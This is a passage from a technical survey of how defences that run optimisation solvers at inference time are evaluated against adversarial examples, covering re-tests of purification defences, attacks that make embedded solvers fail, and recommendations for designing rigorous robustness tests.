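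Gai and colleagues add that the combined system is hard to attack when the attacker does not know the DML-net. This secrecy may help against an outsider, but under Kerckhoffs' principle testers should disregard it. An outsider could also train a similar network on the same public data and try to transfer attacks from it.

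## What re-testing found in other defences that optimise at inference

Only OTAD's designers have published attacks on it, but independent researchers have re-tested more than a dozen other defences that run an optimisation or another iterative procedure on every input. They nearly always measured a lower robust accuracy than the designers had, and often found that the extra computation did not make the underlying model more robust. A few defences kept part of their robustness.

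### Image-cleaning defences from 2018

Total variation minimisation, which Guo, Rana and colleagues proposed in 2018, cleans an image before an ordinary network classifies it. The defence drops pixels at random and then rebuilds the image by solving a convex problem. In a simplified form, with x for the input and P for the pixels that remain, it looks for the image z that minimises

$$\sum_{p\in P}(z_p-x_p)^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z).$$

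The total variation, TV(z), adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the second term favours smooth images. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two terms. Adversarial perturbations often consist of fine, irregular changes, which smoothing should remove.

Guo and colleagues tested this and four other transformations on ImageNet, and the strongest kept over 60% accuracy. They thought it crucial that an attacker could not see the random choices. Athalye and colleagues got past the solver with BPDA, using the identity as the substitute. They handled the randomness with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. The attack produced the chosen wrong label every time. It left 0% accuracy even against the strongest transformation, at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues considered.

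Defense-GAN replaces each input with the closest image its generator can produce, then classifies that image. It searches for the image by gradient descent from several random starting points. Its designers attacked it by unrolling the descent. Even with no limit on the perturbation, the attack succeeded on under 5% of images against the strongest version and 30% against the weakest, which is a clear sign of masked gradients.

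Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with perturbations of ℓ2 length up to about 4 and succeeded on 45% of MNIST images, which left 55% accuracy. Their reparameterised attack would reduce accuracy to 0% if the defence's search were perfect, so improving the search could make the model less robust.

PixelDefend, a third defence from that year, searches the ε-region around the input for the image with the highest probability under a generative model. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed attacks on the whole system, arguing that gradients would vanish over such a long computation. BPDA reduced accuracy to 9%.

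### Nine defences and their static models

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest re-test, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They attacked nine recent defences and compared each with its static model, the same network without the extra step at inference. This comparison shows how much the extra step contributes, since a defence can look robust simply because its underlying network was adversarially trained. The attacker knew everything about the defence except its random draws.

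The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 unless noted. APGD is the self-tuning version of PGD from AutoAttack.

| Defence and what it does for each image | Reported | Re-tested | Static model | Attack that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer: raises confidence in the predicted label | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | RayS |
| HD: raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | Transferred APGD, BPDA, EOT |
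| Contrastive reversal: makes altered copies of the image agree | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | APGD, BPDA, EOT |
| SODEF: passes features through a differential equation | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | Transferred APGD |
| AID-purifier: lowers a detector's estimate that the image is adversarial | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | APGD, BPDA |
| ADP: removes noise with a trained network | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | APGD, EOT |
| ATLD+: takes one step towards what a detector rates as clean | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | APGD |
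| Closed-loop control (ε = 2/255): corrects each layer's activations | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | APGD, BPDA |
| SOAP: reduces the disagreement between two altered copies | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | APGD, BPDA |

The reported figure for closed-loop control comes from a reproduction by Croce and colleagues, because the designers had not released their trained models. The designers' paper gives 50%.

The first five defences in the table build on static models that are already robust. None scored higher than its static model, and four scored lower, three of them by only one or two points. All nine defences slow down classification, from twice the static model's running time for SODEF to 518 times for SOAP.

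ADP is the main exception. Its static model has no robustness, so the 33.7% robust accuracy that remains comes from the defence. AID-purifier also raised robust accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, from 10.5% to 25.0% under the longest attack. But Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% on SVHN with standard adversarial training, which adds no computation at inference.

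### The anti-adversary layer

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, place an optimisation step in front of a trained classifier f. The layer first records the label ŷ that f gives the input. It then changes the image to make f more confident in that label, using the update

$$\gamma^{k+1}=\gamma^{k}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\gamma}L\left(f(x+\gamma^{k}),\,\hat y\right)\right),$$

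where γ is the change to the image and L is the cross-entropy loss. After two steps, f classifies x + γ. The usual step size is α = 0.15, nearly five times the attacker's entire budget of 8/255.

On the strongest of the five robust networks tested, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 60.53% to 79.21%. But making a classifier more confident in its label does not change the label, so the defended and static models give the same answer on almost every input and have the same adversarial examples.

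The attacks missed those examples because the layer distorts the scores. The defended model is highly confident almost everywhere, so the loss is nearly flat and limited numerical precision hides the remaining differences. This hinders both PGD and Square Attack. Croce and colleagues used RayS, which needs only the model's predicted labels, and with 10,000 queries it reduced the accuracy of both models to exactly 66.6%.

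Even that figure is too high, because APGD examples made on the static model reduced both models to 63.7% accuracy. Because the same adversarial examples fool both models, the static model's 60.53% accuracy under AutoAttack is also close to an upper bound on the defended model's accuracy under attack.

Alfarra and colleagues knew that any example that fools the static model also fools theirs. They considered an attacker who exploits this the least realistic case, and described the static model's robust accuracy as a lower bound on their defence's. It is also an upper bound, apart from rare numerical effects. They had also tried label-only attacks, which left both models with 86.0% accuracy, only slightly below the 88.0% on unaltered images. These attacks were clearly too weak, because AutoAttack had already fooled the static model on far more images.

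Another warning sign in their results came from a network trained with a method called MART. Square Attack was weaker than the gradient attacks on this network, but stronger than all of them once the layer was added. With the layer, accuracy was 78.0% under Square Attack and 80.5% under the best gradient attack.

The layer makes some attacks harder for attackers without access to the model's internals. Against NES, which estimates gradients from scores, an otherwise undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 4.8% accuracy after 10,000 queries without the layer and 72.7% with it. These attackers can avoid the problem by switching to a label-only attack.

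### SODEF

SODEF uses a trained network's features as the starting point z(0) of a differential equation, dz/dt = h(z), where h is a small trained network. A numerical solver follows the equation to time 5, and ordinary layers classify the result. Training shapes h so that nearby starting points drift towards the same stable resting point, which should make small perturbations fade. An attacker needs a gradient through a long iterative computation, as with an optimisation solver, although SODEF's solver does not minimise anything.

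SODEF's designers started from a static model with 53.69% robust accuracy and reported 57.76% with SODEF under AutoAttack. They attacked SODEF directly and also tested it on the examples AutoAttack had generated against the static model. However, AutoAttack's software returns the original image whenever its attack fails, and the static model was robust enough that more than half of the transferred images were unaltered. The altered images were poor candidates for transfer because AutoAttack stops once an image fools the static model, without making the model more confident in the wrong answer.

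Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD on the static model with three different losses and kept all the altered images, including those that had not fooled it. On 1,000 test images, SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% with AutoAttack's transferred images and 52.2% with the APGD images. The static model scored 53.9%. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the figures were 66.8%, 58.2% and 59.1%, in the same order.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found that the direct attack SODEF had passed was also faulty, for a separate reason. The original evaluation computed gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second differential equation backwards in time. The method is exact in theory, but numerical errors in the solver can make the gradient inaccurate. Backpropagating through the solver's actual steps instead reduced SODEF's accuracy under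 AutoAttack to 49.28%, more than four points below the static model.

### Recommendations and the RobustBench rule

Published results for several of the other defences should have made their designers suspicious. For SOAP, a one-step attack often beat PGD. For HD and contrastive reversal, simple attacks transferred better than AutoAttack, probably because of the same unaltered images. The designers of closed-loop control argued that differentiating through their optimisation was infeasible. Croce and colleagues treated the optimised corrections as constants and differentiated only the final pass through the network. That was enough to cut accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5% with the same 20-step PGD attack, and APGD lowered it to 5.6%.

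Croce and colleagues recommend six steps for testing such defences:

- Transfer attacks from the static model and from other robust models, including perturbed images that failed to fool the model they were made on.
- Use black-box attacks such as Square and RayS to check that the defence is more robust than its static model.
- Run a strong gradient attack on the full defence where possible, with several losses and restarts.
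- Where gradients fail, try BPDA with several substitutes. For SOAP, averaging the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images worked well.
- Deal with randomness through EOT, or remove it by fixing the random seed at each attack step.
- Design an attack for the specific defence, and expect it to beat the generic ones. If it does not, it is probably faulty.

They suggest that optimisation at inference could still become an advantage if it forced an attacker to use even more computation than the defender.

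In May 2026, *RobustBench* still stated its rule against optimisation loops in its software documentation, so OTAD would not qualify. The ranking does include a large version of SODEF, perhaps because a differential-equation solver does not count as an optimisation loop. SODEF's designers had reported a robust accuracy of 71.28% for that version, but RobustBench lists it at 64.20%, the lowest figure from Croce and colleagues' re-test. Its static model scores higher, at 66.56%, although SODEF is more accurate on unaltered images, at 93.73% compared with 92.23%. The best model listed, an adversarially trained network with no optimisation at inference, has a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

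### Re-tests of diffusion purification

DiffPure, a 2022 defence that Gai and colleagues compare with OTAD, adds random noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps. It does not solve an explicit optimisation problem, but it causes testers the same difficulties as defences that do. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three reasons why AutoAttack fails against such purifiers: gradients vanish or explode over the steps, backpropagation needs too much memory, and the output is highly random.

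The DiffPure paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using AutoAttack with the adjoint method. Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with direct backpropagation through a shorter version of the denoising process, and DiffPure's accuracy under PGD with EOT fell from 74.38% to 46.84%. The same approach reduced the accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, from 75.59% to 24.06%, and that of DISCO, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion, from 47.18% to 0%.

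DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy against BPDA with the identity as a substitute for the purifier. Wang and colleagues explain that the attack is weak here because a diffusion purifier substantially changes even clean images, so the identity imitates it poorly. The identity is a better match for blurring and JPEG compression, which leave a clean image almost unchanged. Gai and colleagues used the same substitute for the image-cleaning defences in their OTAD comparison, so their results may make DiffPure look more robust than it is.

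More recently, *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors in the attack software. Because of rounding, earlier programs could use slightly different time steps in the forward and backward passes. Others averaged too few random samples. The worst case was MimicDiffusion, a defence that starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate it a second time. Standard libraries do not do this by default, and without it the attack gets no useful gradient with respect to the input. Reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. With the missing derivative restored, it fell to 25.78% when the defence took a majority vote over 128 purified copies, and to 2.73% when a single wrong copy counted as a success for the attacker.

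The result for a random defence depends heavily on what counts as a success, as those two figures show. If each purification of an image has a 10% chance of giving the wrong label, the label is correct in a single trial 90% of the time, but correct in all of ten trials only 35% of the time. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under different definitions of success. The classifiers and attack lengths also differ somewhat between rows.

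| Test | The attack succeeds if | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, adjoint gradients | One purification gives a wrong label | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim | One purification gives a wrong label | 46.84 |
| Kassis and colleagues | One purification gives a wrong label | 48.05 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Any of 20 purifications of the final image gives a wrong label | 30.86 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Any of ten purifications gives a wrong label, checked at every attack step | 17.19 |
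| Kassis and colleagues | The majority label of ten purifications is wrong | 39.45 |

Under the same ten-purification rule, 89.06% of unaltered images stayed correct, so bad luck alone does not explain the 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues used only 256 images, so sampling error can shift their figures by up to about six points. *Keep It Real* (2025) reported a similar worst-case result for a diffusion purifier in a smaller test, where 14.1% of 64 initially correct images were still classified correctly after 100 attack steps. That attack ran for two days on two data-centre GPUs. An earlier attempt to train a substitute network for BPDA had taken about 2,000 GPU-hours.

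### The robustness that diffusion purifiers keep

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, separated DiffPure's real robustness from the effect of its randomness. They fixed the random draws so that the attacker and the defence used the same noise. This made the purifier deterministic, so PGD could attack it directly. Accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet at ε = 4/255.

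EOT does not close this gap. It finds a perturbation that works against the average purifier, but the test uses a single random draw. The direction of the EOT perturbation had a correlation of only 0.17 with that of the best perturbation for that draw. Most of DiffPure's apparent robustness therefore came from the attacker not knowing the noise. An outside attacker would not know it either, so the fixed-noise test is stricter than the usual threat model. However, an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets a new draw each time.

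Yuezhang and Wei attribute the remaining 23.7%, well above the 0% of an ordinary network, to the purifier squeezing nearby images together. Purification moved perturbed images further from the clean originals, increasing the average ℓ2 distance from about 1.1 to 3.6. But with fixed noise, it moved all the images in a small neighbourhood in nearly the same direction. The neighbourhood's radius shrank from 1.00 to 0.24, so an attacker's change was much smaller by the time it reached the classifier. More noise squeezed the images further and raised robust accuracy to 35.3%. OTAD's bound on L has a similar aim.

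Kassis and colleagues also attacked purifiers under a different threat model. Their low-frequency attack alters many neighbouring pixels together and limits the change by visual similarity instead of a norm. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 copies. This result is not directly comparable with the figures for ε = 8/255, because the perturbations may exceed that budget. The weakness is not specific to purification, since accuracy fell to 0.78% when DiffPure was combined with an adversarially trained classifier.

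*TARO* (2026) describes a newer purifier that runs an optimisation for each image. Under the low-frequency attack, a recent version of DiffPure scored 0.0%, while TARO stayed substantially more robust, including against examples transferred from that version. These results come from TARO's designers, who used 64 images for the direct attack because each run was slow. DiffPure also looked robust in its designers' tests, until other researchers attacked it with corrected gradients.

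## Inputs that make the solver fail

The attacks described so far try to make a model return a wrong label. A model with an embedded solver can also return no label, because some optimisation problems have no solution and others cause numerical errors that make the solver fail. If an attacker finds an input that produces such a problem, a test that counts only wrong labels will miss the failure.

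### How a solve fails

An optimisation problem is infeasible if no point satisfies all its constraints, for example x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 10. Solvers do not always detect this. Papatheodorou, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic ODYN*, describe formal proofs of infeasibility as numerically fragile. They ran the solvers ProxQP and Gurobi on five contradictory problems with two unknowns each, to find the point that came closest to satisfying the constraints. ProxQP reached its iteration limit on all five and Gurobi on three. A solver that stops this way returns only a timeout to the model that called it.

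Solvers can also fail even when the constraints do not conflict. Papatheodorou and colleagues recorded failure rates of 15.5% for Gurobi and 40.8% for ProxQP on a standard set of difficult QPs, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Katyal lists unreliable solvers among the limitations of general-purpose optimisation layers.

A third cause is a constraint matrix that is singular or nearly so. Consider two equations in which δ is a small number:

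$$x_1+x_2=2,\qquad x_1+(1+\delta)\,x_2=2+\delta .$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives δx₂ = δ, so both unknowns equal 1. An error of 0.001 in the second right-hand side changes x₂ to 1 + 0.001/δ. The condition number κ = σ_max/σ_min measures this sensitivity. Here σ_max and σ_min are the matrix's largest and smallest singular values, which are the most and the least that the matrix can stretch a vector.

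| δ | Condition number | x₂ after an error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 1.001 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 1.01 |
| 0.001 | 4,002 | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 400 million | 100,001 |
| 0 | infinite | no solution |

Single-precision numbers, the usual kind in deep learning, hold about seven digits, so a condition number above 10 million can leave no correct digit in the answer. At δ = 0 the two original equations are identical, and a program that divides by δ computes 0/0. Floating-point arithmetic represents this undefined result as NaN ("not a number"). Nearly every calculation that uses a NaN produces another, so one NaN can spread to all the class scores.

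Some software returns a wrong answer without warning. When Wong and colleagues gave an infeasible problem to qpth, the solver that came with OptNet, it returned an ordinary number, although a second solver reported the problem as infeasible. They also found that equation-solving routines in PyTorch and TensorFlow gave badly wrong answers for singular matrices.

### Steering the constraint matrix towards singularity

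In *Beyond NaN*, Wong and colleagues attack networks that compute the matrix A in a QP's equality constraints Az = b. The attacker knows all the network's weights and looks for any valid input, such as an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, that makes the solver fail to produce a usable output. The main experiments set no perturbation budget, because any such input is a problem for a system that must respond in real time. With some hand-tuning, Wong and colleagues also found attack images close to the originals, at ℓ∞ distances of up to 0.2 for puzzles and 0.32 for traffic signs, though both are far above the usual 8/255.

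Let A(u) be the matrix that the network computes from input u. All three attacks adjust u by gradient descent, but they have different targets.

- The zero-row attack copies A, replaces its first row or column with zeros to get a target A′, and reduces the distance between A(u) and A′. If A has fewer rows than columns, the zeroed row turns one equation into 0 = b₁, which is impossible unless b₁ is also zero.
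- The closest-matrix attack factorises A as UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values. It sets the smallest one to zero and multiplies the factors together again to get A′. No singular matrix is closer to A, and the distance between them is exactly σ_min.
- The condition-number attack has no target matrix. It follows the gradient of log κ(A(u)) to make the condition number as large as possible.

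These gradients pass only through the network in front of the solver, so the attacker does not need the solver's derivative. A plain solver call that stops PGD therefore does not stop these attacks. A gradient-free version could search for inputs with a small σ_min without running the solver.

Wong and colleagues tested the attacks on three tasks. In the synthetic task, the model assigns lists of 500 random numbers to bins, using a constraint matrix of 40 × 50 or 50 × 50. They attacked 30 inputs on each of ten trained models. In Jigsaw Sudoku, the network reads an image of a 4 × 4 puzzle whose coloured regions determine some of the constraints. In the speed planner from the first section, the traffic sign determines the equality constraints. The attacker could change the image of the sign but not the sensor readings or the car's physical limits. Each image task used 30 test images. The table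 gives the percentage of attacks that produced a NaN.

| Task | Zero row or column | Closest singular matrix | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 40 × 50 | 100 | 0.67 | 85.33 |
| Synthetic, 50 × 50 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Jigsaw Sudoku | 100 | 6.67 | 53.33 |
| Speed planning | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The closest-matrix attack does worst because of rounding, although in theory it should be the easiest, since its target requires the smallest change to A. Multiplying the factors together takes many operations, each of which rounds its result. The resulting target matrix is almost never exactly singular, so the solver can often still handle it. A row of zeros does not have this problem, because computers store zero exactly. In the condition-number attack, the condition number often levelled off at a high value that was still too low to cause a failure.

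The network's activation function also affects which attacks work. A network that uses rectified linear units to compute A can easily produce a row of exact zeros. All three attacks could produce NaNs in a version of the speed planner with these units, but only the zero-row attack worked on the version in the table, which used a smoother unit.

### Bounding the condition number

Wong and colleagues' defence modifies A before the solver receives it. If κ(A) exceeds a chosen bound B, the defence factorises A and raises every small singular value to a minimum:

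$$\sigma_i' = \max\left(\sigma_i,\ \sigma_{\max}/B\right).$$

The new matrix A′ has a condition number of at most B. The pseudocode in Wong and colleagues' AAAI 2023 paper and its preprint mistakenly has min where this formula has max. For singular values of 2 and 0 with B = 100, the correct rule gives 2 and 0.02. The printed rule gives 0.02 and 0, which leaves the matrix singular, so code that copies it provides no protection.

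With B set to 2, 10, 100 or 200, none of the three attacks produced a NaN on any task. The defence also often improved performance. Accuracy on Jigsaw Sudoku rose from 91% to 96% at B = 10, although results varied widely between training runs. Wong and colleagues suggest that well-conditioned matrices give more stable gradients during training. Without the defence, only 12.8% of training runs for the speed planner with rectified linear units succeeded.

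A number in the output is not necessarily the right answer. Wong and colleagues prove that, for a solution x* of the original equations and a solution x′ of the modified ones,

$$\|A'-A\|\le\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{B},\qquad \frac{\|x^*-x'\|}{\|x'\|}\le\frac{\kappa(A)}{B}.$$

The defence acts only when κ(A) is greater than B, so the second bound is then above 1 and allows an error larger than the answer. In the two-equation example with δ = 0.001 and the error of 0.001, the exact solution is (0, 2). With B = 100, the defence returns about (0.98, 1.03), which misses each equation by only 0.0005 but is far from the exact solution. An attacker who can no longer cause a NaN may therefore still be able to cause a wrong decision.

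The defence also does not change the inequality constraints. Even a well-conditioned A can require a negative speed when an inequality constraint forbids one. In the speed planner with rectified linear units, the output violated the constraints 38.6% of the time, averaged across all models. Such violations can occur without producing a NaN.

Wong and colleagues describe a separate attack on inequalities. It uses Farkas' lemma, by which the system Gz ≤ h has no solution exactly when there are weights y ≥ 0 such that Gᵀy = 0 and hᵀy < 0. For example, adding z ≤ 2 and −z ≤ −10 with weights of 1 and 1 gives 0 ≤ −8, a contradiction. The attack changes the input until such weights exist. Wong and colleagues demonstrated it on a 2 × 2 matrix and found it much slower on larger ones.

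The zero-row attack still succeeded on every model when σ_max was limited, as it is in Lipschitz networks, because limiting the largest singular value does not keep the smallest one away from zero. A model can therefore be vulnerable to this attack even if the part before the solver has a small Lipschitz constant.

### Layers that accept contradictory constraints

Most recent work on this problem aims to keep training or robot control running, not to resist attackers. *Leveraging augmented-Lagrangian techniques for differentiating over infeasible quadratic programs in machine learning* (Bambade, Schramm and colleagues, 2024) develops a QP layer for problems that may become infeasible during training. *A Hybrid Learning-to-Optimize Framework for Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming* (2025) adds slack variables that let the solution violate constraints with a penalty. Under mild conditions,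 its layer returns the point with the best objective value among those that violate the constraints least.

Papatheodorou and colleagues use a squared penalty. For equality constraints, their layer minimises

$$\tfrac12 z^{\top}Qz+q^{\top}z+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|Az-b\|^2,$$

where a smaller γ punishes violations more heavily. Given the contradictory constraints z = 1 and z = −2, it settles near the midpoint, −0.5. On the standard set of difficult QPs, this relaxation cut their own solver's failure rate from 15.5% to 3.9% at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, but only from 16.5% to 15.5% at 10⁻⁹. The layer's gradients also agreed closely with finite differences on infeasible problems, so a white-box attacker could keep using them there.

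In a defence, this kind of layer replaces a visible failure with an answer that may break the constraints. A robustness argument that depends on those constraints no longer applies to that answer.

### How far OTAD is exposed

This kind of attacker can manipulate much less in OTAD, because no network computes its constraint matrix. In OTAD's first problem, every inequality compares two of the unknown values u_i, so the coefficients are always 1 and −1. The input affects only the constants, through the choice of neighbours. The second problem, the QCP, always has a solution because the unknown v has no upper limit and a large enough v satisfies every constraint. The zero-row attack therefore has no direct counterpart in OTAD.

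The first problem can still be infeasible, and an attacker can cause this by moving the image to where its neighbours conflict. OTAD's retry loop then relaxes L and l. In exact arithmetic, the loop always ends if all the neighbours are different images. Raising L and lowering l by equal steps makes the term lL‖x_i − x_j‖² in inequality (15) negative, and its magnitude grows faster than the denominator. The right side eventually falls low enough for any values u_i to satisfy the inequality.

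The number of retries depends on how badly the neighbours' features conflict. If the features of two neighbours differ by ρ times the distance between the images, in the opposite direction, then adding (15) for the two orders of the pair shows that l must fall to −ρ or below. With OTAD's MNIST steps of 0.2, a pair with ρ = 10 needs at least 50 retries. The algorithm as Gai and colleagues print it has no limit on retries, so an attacker could try to slow OTAD down instead of causing a wrong output.

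The QCP can also be slow to solve. With ten ImageNet training images per class, solving it took 11.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 26.8 seconds. A few solves therefore took far longer than average, and a 30-second time limit might cut some of them off.

### Scoring a failed solve

A NaN or a missing answer is not a correct label, so an attack that causes one counts as a success on that image. Some systems can safely decline to answer, such as by passing the image to a person, and for those the tester should also report missing answers separately. If an attack on 1,000 images finds wrong labels for 300 and only missing answers for another 50, robust accuracy is 65%, or 70% if declining is acceptable.

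Ordinary attack code often handles NaNs badly. Testing whether a NaN is less than another number always returns false, so Square Attack would reject the proposal that caused the failure and carry on. In SPSA, one NaN margin makes the whole gradient estimate NaN, and the next step turns every pixel into NaN. If all the class scores are NaN, NumPy's `argmax` returns the first class, so images from that class would count as correctly classified and all others as misclassified. The tester therefore has to check for NaNs before computing a margin or a label.

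The search should save any input that makes the solver fail and then continue looking for a wrong label, since a failure and a wrong label have different consequences. A second search can target failures directly, using the condition number, the solver's iteration count or the number of retries as its score. The tester should rerun each saved input alone on the unmodified model, because a failure may come from the test's batching or hardware settings.

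A time-out counts as a failure if the deployed model would enforce the same limit. If only the test program imposes the limit, the tester should rerun the query with more time before classifying the result. Dropping slow queries and recording the attack as unsuccessful would overstate the model's robustness. Iteration limits are easier to reproduce than time limits, because the number of iterations the solver completes in a given time depends on the machine.

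When the solver fails, many systems return a fallback answer, such as a default label or the output of an undefended network. The tester should score whatever label the deployed system returns, and record how often the fallback produced it. An attacker may find it easier to trigger the fallback and fool the undefended network than to fool the solver. A fixed default label makes images of that class look robust whenever the solver fails.

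OTAD's relaxed constants and replaced neighbours are also fallbacks, although the user sees an ordinary label. Recording the final L and l and the neighbours used for each query would show whether successful attacks concentrate on queries that triggered a fallback. The tester can catch silent errors like those in qpth by substituting the returned solution into the constraints and measuring the largest violation, which takes far less time than another solve.

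## How to design a test of a solver-based defence

Many of the misleading results in the earlier sections came from faults in the test, such as too few queries, a poor substitute gradient or a component that nobody attacked. A tester can avoid most of these faults by deciding in advance what to attack, running the attacks in a sensible order and then testing the attacks themselves. This section uses OTAD as its example, but most of the steps apply to any model with an embedded solver.

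### The model and the attacker

The tester should first record exactly which model the test covers. For an embedded solver, the record includes the package, its version, the type of algorithm, the tolerance, the iteration limit and the number of processor threads. OTAD's first optimisation problem has many valid solutions, so changing any of these settings could change the label it gives some images. The tester should also run a few hundred images twice, once singly and once in shuffled batches. If the features differ between the two runs by more than the solver tolerance can explain, the output is not reproducible, and a single successful attack on an image may be luck.

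The tester then states the norm, the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep some information secret, as with a cipher's key, if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. OTAD's training images and neighbour network are not easy to replace, because doing so means collecting new data or retraining, so the attacker should have access to both.

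Designers can help testers by releasing the tested model with a single command that runs the whole defence on one image. Carlini and colleagues report that when Athalye and colleagues re-tested defences in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

### The parts to attack

An attacker needs only one weak component, so the tester lists every component and picks at least one attack for each. Seven of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested use another network besides the classifier. OTAD-T also has one, the DML-net, which was the weakest part of the most accurate version. The table gives a possible list for OTAD.

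| Component | What the attacker tries to do | Suitable attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour search | Bring in training images from another class | PGD on the DML-net, or moves towards rival training images |
| First problem, for the values u_i | Make the neighbours conflict, or change their order | Search that maximises the number of retries |
| QCP | Shift the weights towards another class's features | Exact derivative, BPDA, Square Attack |
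| Linear classifier | Exploit classes with nearly tied scores | Margin attack on each wrong class in turn |
| Fallbacks and time limits | Force a default answer | Search for slow or failed solves |

The tester also needs versions of the model with parts removed. Replacing the solver's weights with equal ones leaves a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the same neighbour search. If this classifier's robust accuracy is about the same as OTAD's, the solver contributes little to robustness.

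Carlini and colleagues also recommend checking the attack code on an undefended version. The original network can serve as that version, because a working PGD program should break it almost completely. The equal-weight version is unsuitable because its output changes only when the neighbour set does, and its gradient is zero everywhere else.

### The order of the attacks

A tester can save time by starting with the attacks that need the fewest solver runs and dropping each image as soon as one attack succeeds on it.

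1. Transferred attacks and the attack on the neighbour network need one solver run per image. For the transfers, Carlini and colleagues suggest fooling several source models at once, with high confidence, and including an adversarially trained model among them.
2. PGD with the exact derivative needs one solver run per step. The tester first compares the derivative with finite differences on a few images, and counts the images where it is zero.
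3. BPDA takes about as long and should use several substitutes.
4. Score-based attacks need thousands of solver runs per image, but they also work where the gradient is zero.
5. Label-only attacks are usually the slowest. They can succeed where the scores are flat or distorted, especially if they start from training images of other classes.

A test should include both untargeted and targeted gradient attacks, because either can succeed where the other fails. An untargeted attack typically lowers the true class's score, while a targeted one raises the score of a particular wrong class. For OTAD, the classes of nearby training images are natural first targets.

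The final score uses the worst result for each image. With n images x_i, labels y_i and a set A of attacks, it is

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{a\in A}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x_i))=y_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the model still gives the right label and 0 if it does not. The result is never higher than the accuracy under the best single attack.

The same records allow an image-by-image comparison of gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. Suppose PGD breaks 500 of 1,000 images and Square Attack breaks 450, so PGD looks stronger, as a gradient-based attack should. If 100 of Square Attack's successes are on images that PGD did not break, robust accuracy is 40%, not 50%, and PGD's gradient may be useless on those 100. Carlini and colleagues advise looking for what such images have in common. For OTAD, the tester can check whether a single neighbour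 had all the weight or whether the successful perturbation changed the neighbour set.

A fair comparison also gives each attack similar computing time. In experiments on transfer attacks, Suya and colleagues found that a time limit, unlike a fixed number of iterations, let faster attacks run for longer and succeed more often. For OTAD, the number of solver runs is a good measure of time. In Gai and colleagues' MNIST test, BPDA had 100 steps per image and Square Attack had up to 2,000 queries. With 2,000 solver runs, BPDA could have had 20 separate starts of 100 steps each.

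### Curves for queries and perturbation size

The tester should plot accuracy against the number of queries and raise the limit until the curve flattens, because a single robust accuracy figure does not show whether the search had finished. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations and checking whether the attack finds anything more. OTAD's MNIST result under Square Attack would fail this check because accuracy at ε = 3 fell by 14.7 points between 500 and 2,000 queries, or about 7 points per doubling. White-box attacks on ordinary networks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, but some defences have required a million.

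For Square Attack, each point on the curve needs a separate run, because its schedule of square sizes depends on the query limit.

A flat curve can also mean that the search is stuck. For example, PGD gives a flat curve from the first step if the gradient is exactly zero. Restarts from random points help to tell the two cases apart, and Carlini and colleagues report that using at least ten is effective. But if each start has a 26% chance of breaking an image, all ten will still fail about 5% of the time. With 50 starts, a chance of about 6% per start gives the same failure rate.

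The second curve shows accuracy against ε and should continue until accuracy reaches zero. On MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9. At ε = 9, an attacker can therefore replace at least half of the images with a real image of another digit. If an otherwise accurate classifier's accuracy under attack is still well above 50% at ε = 9, the attack is faulty.

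An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation gives the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size in one run. An attack with a fixed perturbation budget has to run several times, but a binary search for each image limits the number of runs. For example, six runs can narrow the range 0–9 to an interval about 0.14 wide.

### What the masking checks can miss

The five warning signs of gradient masking from the first section can reveal a fault, but their absence does not prove that the gradients are sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues demonstrated this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) with parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise of a learned strength inside a network. The defence's designers had observed none of the five signs.

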